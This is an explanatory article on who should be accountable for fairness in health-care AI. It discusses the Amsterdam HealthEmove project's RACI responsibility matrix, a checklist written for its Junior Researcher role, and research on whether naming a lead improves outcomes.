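They could still do the easiest part of the work themselves. Most hospitals record when a patient arrives, when a doctor orders a test and whether the family needs an interpreter, so they could check whether children whose families need one wait longer for tests. This requires no access to a vendor's model, and it would be worthwhile even in a hospital that uses no AI, because a late blood test itself endangers a child.

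## An Amsterdam health-record project that mapped responsibility by role

HEAAL lists the roles that should take part in each decision about a model, but it doesn't mark any as accountable. Researchers in Amsterdam have tried to specify who is accountable in a project called HealthEmove. In *Translating algorithmic fairness into health practice*, Altamirano, Anadria and colleagues (2026) questioned the project's staff about fairness, assigned 22 fairness tasks to roles, and wrote a checklist for one role, the Junior Researcher.

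HealthEmove is a health-record app that the Amsterdam Health & Technology Institute is developing for people who move often and live in difficult circumstances, such as refugees, asylum seekers and undocumented migrants. A doctor seeing such a patient for the first time may have no medical history, and may repeat a test or delay treatment. Patients can store their documents in the app and share them with each new doctor. *Undocumented migrants’ and asylum seekers’ healthcare rights and (medical) data protection* explains that the pilot version had no link to doctors' own record systems, because these patients lack the identification numbers that a link requires.

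The pilot ran on a British company's software. Since 2025 the team has been redesigning the app with De Digitale Voordeur (Digital Front Door), a care and welfare platform whose partners include the city of Amsterdam, a health insurer and a university hospital. With so many organisations involved, a task can be left unassigned between employers as well as between professions. But the AI features were still in development, so the team could assign responsibility for them before anyone depended on them.

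### What the staff said about ownership

The researchers identified 15 people with relevant roles, and 11 of them took part between December 2025 and January 2026. The four who did not take part had roles adjacent to the project rather than in it. Of the 11 participants, four did mainly technical work and seven worked mainly in areas such as project leadership, law, ethics or public health. In writing or in an interview, they answered 22 open questions based on the Fairness-to-Action framework from the Dutch survey. The questionnaire also covered who was in charge of fairness, which the survey had not.

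Participants mostly saw technical staff as experts on the models, and project leaders, product owners and governance staff as the people who set priorities and made final decisions. Some argued that the people who build a system should not define fairness alone. They wanted advisory or independent oversight bodies, which did not exist yet. The app's intended users rarely had a direct part in defining solutions.

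It is normal for one person to have the expertise and another the authority, but they need a reliable way to reach each other. People at HealthEmove mostly relied on meetings, conversations with a knowledgeable colleague and online searches. Many participants, especially managers, described their own knowledge as partial. Several assumed that technical experts, researchers or regulators knew the rest, but were not sure what that was or how it applied to the project. Similarly, everyone in the hypothetical hospital assumed that a colleague was dealing with fairness.

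Participants said fairness goals were hard to act on because the goals had no clear owner and because knowledge, time and data were limited. They also depended on senior or outside people, could not always see inside the models they used, and had to protect users' privacy. One participant said, "Behavior doesn't change unless there is a value for business," although not everyone agreed. Another participant said the organisations furthest from the daily work were the keenest on fairness but understood it least.

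These answers are more direct evidence of unclear ownership than the Dutch survey could provide. But they come from one project, and the researchers do not report how many of the 11 participants named each barrier.

### A 21-point gap that staff might not notice

Participants also read about a hypothetical feature that would predict whether an uploaded medical document mentions a chronic illness. Its accuracy was about 21 percentage points higher for women aged 60 and over than for all other adults. The researchers could not see what users had stored in the app, so they got this figure by training a simple model on a UN refugee agency survey of 5,274 adults in seven European countries. The model predicted chronic illness from survey answers, such as recent health problems and access to care, not from documents.

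Participants then scored several statements about the problem from 1 to 5.

| Question | Average score |
|---|---|
| Does it need coordination between roles? | 4.4 |
| Is it important to act? | 4.2 |
| Does it matter for equitable support? | 4.1 |
| Could it affect users' trust? | 4.1 |
| How serious is it? | 3.9 |
| How confident are you that the team would identify and interpret it? | 3.3 |

It is easy to agree that a hypothetical problem needs coordination, so the high scores are weak evidence of what the staff would do. The low confidence score is more informative, because people who wanted to make their project look good would have had a reason to raise it. Answers to the confidence question also varied the most. One participant expected the team to miss the problem and said, "I don't think the monitoring will be done."

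A model can be 80% accurate for a group in which 80% have a chronic illness by labelling everyone as ill, so higher accuracy does not show that the model serves older women better. Altamirano and colleagues used accuracy because everyone could understand it, but did not treat it as a measure of fairness. In a real case, after the team identified the gap, someone with technical training would have to break the errors down, and someone who knows the users would have to judge which errors do more harm.

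### Reading a responsibility matrix

To make such coordination explicit, the researchers used RACI, a project-management method that gives people one of four roles in each task. The Responsible person does the work, and the Accountable person makes sure it gets done. A Consulted person provides advice or information, and an Informed person hears about progress without contributing. In *Creating effective academic research teams*, Brower, Nicklas and colleagues (2020) describe teaching the method to medical researchers at Wake Forest University in North Carolina. A team lists its tasks, chooses only one Accountable person for each to avoid confusion, and then assigns the other roles.

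Altamirano and colleagues applied the same rule to 22 tasks, one for each question in the framework. Each task had exactly one Accountable role, and no role could have more than one letter for it. They assigned letters to roles rather than individuals, so a new employee can see which tasks come with the job. They worked from project documents and the interviews, and settled unclear cases with the project's leaders.

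The completed matrix is not public, partly because readers could recognise the people in it, so the following example uses invented assignments. It represents a team's unchecked first draft for the feature that reads uploaded documents.

| Task | Project leader | Data analyst | Developer | Legal and ethics adviser | Junior Researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide how large a gap between groups is acceptable | A | R | I | A | C |
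| Compare errors between groups before launch | A | R | C | I | R |
| Correct the feature if the gap is too large | A | C | R | C | I |
| Repeat the comparison after launch | I | C | C | I | R |

The top row has two As. Suppose a test shows that the feature reads 90% of Dutch documents correctly but only 80% of Arabic ones. The project leader wants to launch on time and accepts the difference, but the adviser rejects it. Each can cite an A in support. Or each might assume that the other has set a limit, leaving the analyst with nothing to compare the result with.

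The team can solve this by changing one A to a C, but RACI has no rule for choosing which one. The leader probably controls the budget for a correction but also has to meet the launch date. The adviser is more independent of that date, but their decision would have little effect unless the leader agreed to follow it. This five-person team faces Thompson's conflict between independence and inside knowledge.

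The bottom row has no A. The Junior Researcher is supposed to repeat the comparison after launch, but nobody has to make sure this happens or act on the result. If the Junior Researcher leaves, the monitoring could stop without anyone deciding to stop it. If a row had an A but no R, somebody would answer for work that no one was doing.

Brower and colleagues also recommend reading down the columns to find people with too much or too little to do. The project leader here has three As, and may not have time for all three if they also answer for the budget, the partners and the deadline.

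*Strengthening global health security* describes a case of double assignment in a project run by Public Health England, then the national public health agency, to help other countries meet international rules on health emergencies. A RACI analysis found that the project lead, the technical leads and the country leads were jointly responsible or accountable for several of the same functions. The country leads also had no budget of their own and needed approval from managers in London for every change. Holding only one person accountable for each function would have made the matrix clearer, but the country leads would still have had no budget.

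A finished matrix that follows the rule of exactly one Accountable role (A) per task cannot show how much the staff disagreed. Altamirano and colleagues told contributors to record disagreement in a notes column instead of forcing an answer, and those notes might be better evidence of unclear ownership than the final letters. The matrix also mixes how people already divided the tasks with how they expected to divide them, so an A might refer to a leader who makes the decision every month or one who has never made it.

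The tasks are also less specific than those in the illustration. They concern how people on the project find, share, apply and review knowledge about fairness. One task is to monitor how fairness practices are used over time, but none of the 22 questions, at least in their short form, is about who can delay a feature or switch it off. A team could therefore assign all 22 tasks without establishing who has that power.

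### One task on the Junior Researcher's checklist

Altamirano and colleagues then turned part of the matrix into two pages of guidance for the Junior Researcher, who was Responsible for several tasks that depended on other people. One page gives advice based on the interviews, such as when to record a situation, how to pass on a concern and what to hand over to a successor. The other is a checklist of six tasks. Like the company checklists, this checklist prompts people to act at set moments, but it is written for one role rather than a whole team.

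Each checklist item has a trigger, an action, a purpose, and the roles to consult and inform. The actions involve writing in a shared "Fairness Knowledge Document". One of the six tasks, barrier assessment, is to record what prevents the team from acting on a fairness goal. The table shows that task in an invented case.

| Part of the item | Illustrative content |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Testers say the feature often misreads Arabic documents, but the project has too few of them to check |
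| Action | Record the problem, what is missing, who could supply it and when to look again |
| Purpose | Make sure that nobody mistakes a missing test for a good result |
| Consult | The data analyst, about how many documents a reliable test would need |
| Inform | The legal and ethics adviser |

Suppose the analyst replies that the test needs 200 Arabic documents. The Junior Researcher can record this but cannot pay a translator or ask a partner clinic for help without the project leader's approval. If the leader is Accountable for this task, they appear in neither of the last two rows, because each role gets only one letter per task and the checklist has no column for the Accountable role. The Junior Researcher could complete every step without the leader hearing about the problem.

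The advice on escalating concerns is meant to help in such cases, but the two people who assessed the guidance gave that part 4 and 3 out of 5 for usability, the lowest combined score of any part. Two assessors are too few to rank the parts reliably. Still, an extra column naming the Accountable role and the date by which that person has to reply would be an easy improvement.

The assessors also found that two tasks overlapped, because the same event could be both a fairness-related situation to record and a barrier to follow up, as with the Arabic documents. A Junior Researcher who is unsure where to record an event may record it twice or not at all.

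### Responsible for several tasks, Accountable for none

The matrix did not make the Junior Researcher Accountable for any of the 22 tasks. This is sensible, because a junior employee should not have to answer for decisions that only a leader can make. But it also leaves the Junior Researcher owning none of the tasks, because the checklist clarifies expectations without granting any power.

Altamirano and colleagues chose this role to show that the procedure could work, and they suggest that later studies write guidance for several roles. A project leader's checklist would be a harder test. It would have to specify how soon the leader must answer a recorded concern, how large a gap would stop a launch, and who decides when the leader is away. The other cases left these questions open, and a leader might be less willing than a junior colleague to have the answers written down.

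The Junior Researcher's records could still put some pressure on leaders, because a leader who received a dated note about a problem would find it hard to deny knowing about it. The records also remain available when staff change, which matters at HealthEmove because roles changed during the project and some participants had only recently joined.

A junior employee may hesitate to record a problem that will delay a manager's project. Some participants said that being open about fairness problems could mean extra work, slower delivery and friction with colleagues. The checklist also adds to the Junior Researcher's workload. Unless a manager sets aside time for it, it could become another form of the invisible labour that technology company employees described.

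### Ratings from inside the project

Only the Junior Researcher and a close colleague, a Research Assistant, assessed the guidance. Both gave it 5 for clarity and 4 for relevance and usability, but one gave it 4 and the other 3 for whether someone could use it without further help. One of them had already started to follow the advice. No project leader or developer assessed it, so it is unknown whether they would respond to concerns the Junior Researcher raised with them.

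All 11 participants rated the framework's 22 questions, with averages of 4.4 for clarity, 4.4 for relevance and 4.2 for usability. Three of them co-wrote the paper. Without their ratings, the averages were 4.3, 4.2 and 4.0, which implies that those three rated usability at roughly 4.7. The other eight also worked with the project, and the researcher who interviewed them had helped to create the framework, so some may have given higher ratings to be polite.

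The researchers had planned to review any question that received a score of 1. None did, so they revised no questions on that basis, although participants gave 26 scores of 2. A stricter rule might have led them to rewrite some questions.

Participants were less enthusiastic about using the framework as a whole. They rated it 3.5 for practical usefulness and 3.1 for feasibility, and in their comments they cited workload, competing priorities and a lack of concrete guidance. The feasibility rating is probably the most useful of these ratings, because it concerns whether a busy team would use the framework at all. Completing the questionnaire once took an average of 44 minutes.

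No refugees, undocumented migrants or other intended users took part. Their absence could affect both the ratings and the matrix, because the matrix's tasks came from the framework and its assignments came from project documents and staff interviews. An undocumented patient might care more about who else could see the record than about differences in accuracy, and might want someone to be accountable for that access. Altamirano and colleagues recommend that users and community representatives review the assignments and help design the guidance.

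The study also did not measure any effect on fairness, and could hardly have done so because the AI features were unfinished. It shows that researchers can map responsibilities across a project with many partners and that two colleagues found the resulting checklist clear. It is unknown whether the checklist will help anyone find or correct a disparity sooner.

### Evidence on naming a lead in other fields

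Research on RACI elsewhere does little to fill this gap. *Operationalizing interprofessional collaborative practice*, a review of teamwork in health care, links unclear roles to duplicated and missed tasks, but there is little evidence that a RACI matrix solves this problem. Brower and colleagues call the matrix's early impact "remarkable" based on comments from two teams, whose project managers said it balanced the workload and helped new members understand who did what. *Operationalizing Accountability for Integrated Care*, a study of a partnership of care providers in Ontario, recommends a RACI matrix but did not test one.

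There is more evidence on the narrower question of whether putting someone in charge helps. The closest parallel to fairness work is *Why Firms Need Diversity Managers and Task Forces*, in which Dobbin and Kalev followed 816 American companies from 1971 to 2002. They found that the share of managers from underrepresented groups grew after a company appointed a diversity manager or a task force. In the average company, for example, a task force raised the share of managers who were white women from about 20% to 23% after about seven years. Most other measures, including diversity training, had smaller effects.

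Interviews at 89 companies suggested that this happened because diversity managers kept asking about decisions, such as why a manager had hired one applicant and not another, and managers took more care when they expected the question. A medical director who asked for the subgroup evaluation of every model might have a similar effect. The study was not an experiment, though, and companies that appointed someone may also have become more committed to diversity in ways the data do not capture. The success of task forces also complicates RACI's rule, because a group can apparently do the job if the company gives it a clear mandate.

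Universities had less success. Bradley, Garven and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Chief Diversity Officers on Diverse Faculty Hiring*, studied American universities with at least 4,000 students from 2001 to 2016. According to JBHE's *Study Finds That the Presence of Chief Diversity Officers Does Not Improve* (2018), they found no significant evidence that appointing a chief diversity officer changed existing trends in the hiring of underrepresented groups. Creating a senior post therefore doesn't guarantee an effect. This may be because academic departments have a large say in whom they hire, leaving a central officer with little influence.

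In April 2014, England's National Health Service gave every patient aged 75 or over a "named accountable" general practitioner, hoping that patients would see the same doctor more often and stay out of hospital. In *The impact of a named GP scheme on continuity of care*, Tammes, Payne and colleagues (2019) compared these patients with slightly younger ones not yet in the scheme, using data from the two years before and after it began. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means always seeing the same doctor, the average fell from 0.43 to 0.40 among the older patients and from 0.42 to 0.40 among the younger ones, and the difference between the two declines was not significant. The share of older patients with an emergency admission rose from 19.9% to 26.2%, a bigger increase than among the younger patients, but the researchers could not say whether the scheme contributed.

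For many patients, the main change was learning the name of a doctor. Most practices already listed a doctor for each patient in their computer systems, who did not have to be the one the patient usually saw. The scheme did not guarantee appointments with that doctor, who might work part-time or be fully booked. A hospital that adds a name to a matrix without changing that person's schedule could expect a similar result.

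A lead may also make no difference if the team has little room to improve. *Hands-On Times, Adherence to Recommendations and Variance in Execution* (Rifai, Sellmann and colleagues, 2020) describes a randomised trial in which 286 teams of doctors resuscitated a mannequin, some with a designated leader and some without. Having a leader had no effect on the share of time teams spent on chest compressions (P = 0.99). But the researchers picked each leader at random just before the exercise and gave them no leadership training. The teams also had far less room to improve than most teams doing fairness work, because they already spent 88% to 90% of the time on compressions and earlier research had found no further benefit to survival above 81%.

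Many hospitals rely on a champion, someone who volunteers or is appointed to promote a new practice. *The effectiveness of champions in implementing innovations in health care* (Santos, Graham and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 35 studies. Five of the seven studies of whole organisations found that those with champions were more likely to adopt the new practice, but the evidence on individual staff and on patients' health was mixed or scarce. Most of the studies recorded only whether a champion was present, so they cannot show how much time or authority a champion needs.

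In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found that naming a safety lead with the power to change any file often improved safety in teams of AI agents, most reliably when the team also had a written safety specification. The study did not test human teams or measure fairness.

Together, the studies of people suggest that a named lead needs time and some influence over other people's decisions. None of them compared leads with and without these, so this is an interpretation of mixed results. HealthEmove could test it on a small scale before its AI features reach patients. The researchers could ask each member of staff separately who decides what to do if an AI feature works worse for one group, then ask again after everyone has seen the matrix. They could then give the team test documents on which the feature fails for one language, and record how long someone takes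 to notice, tell the Accountable person and get a decision.
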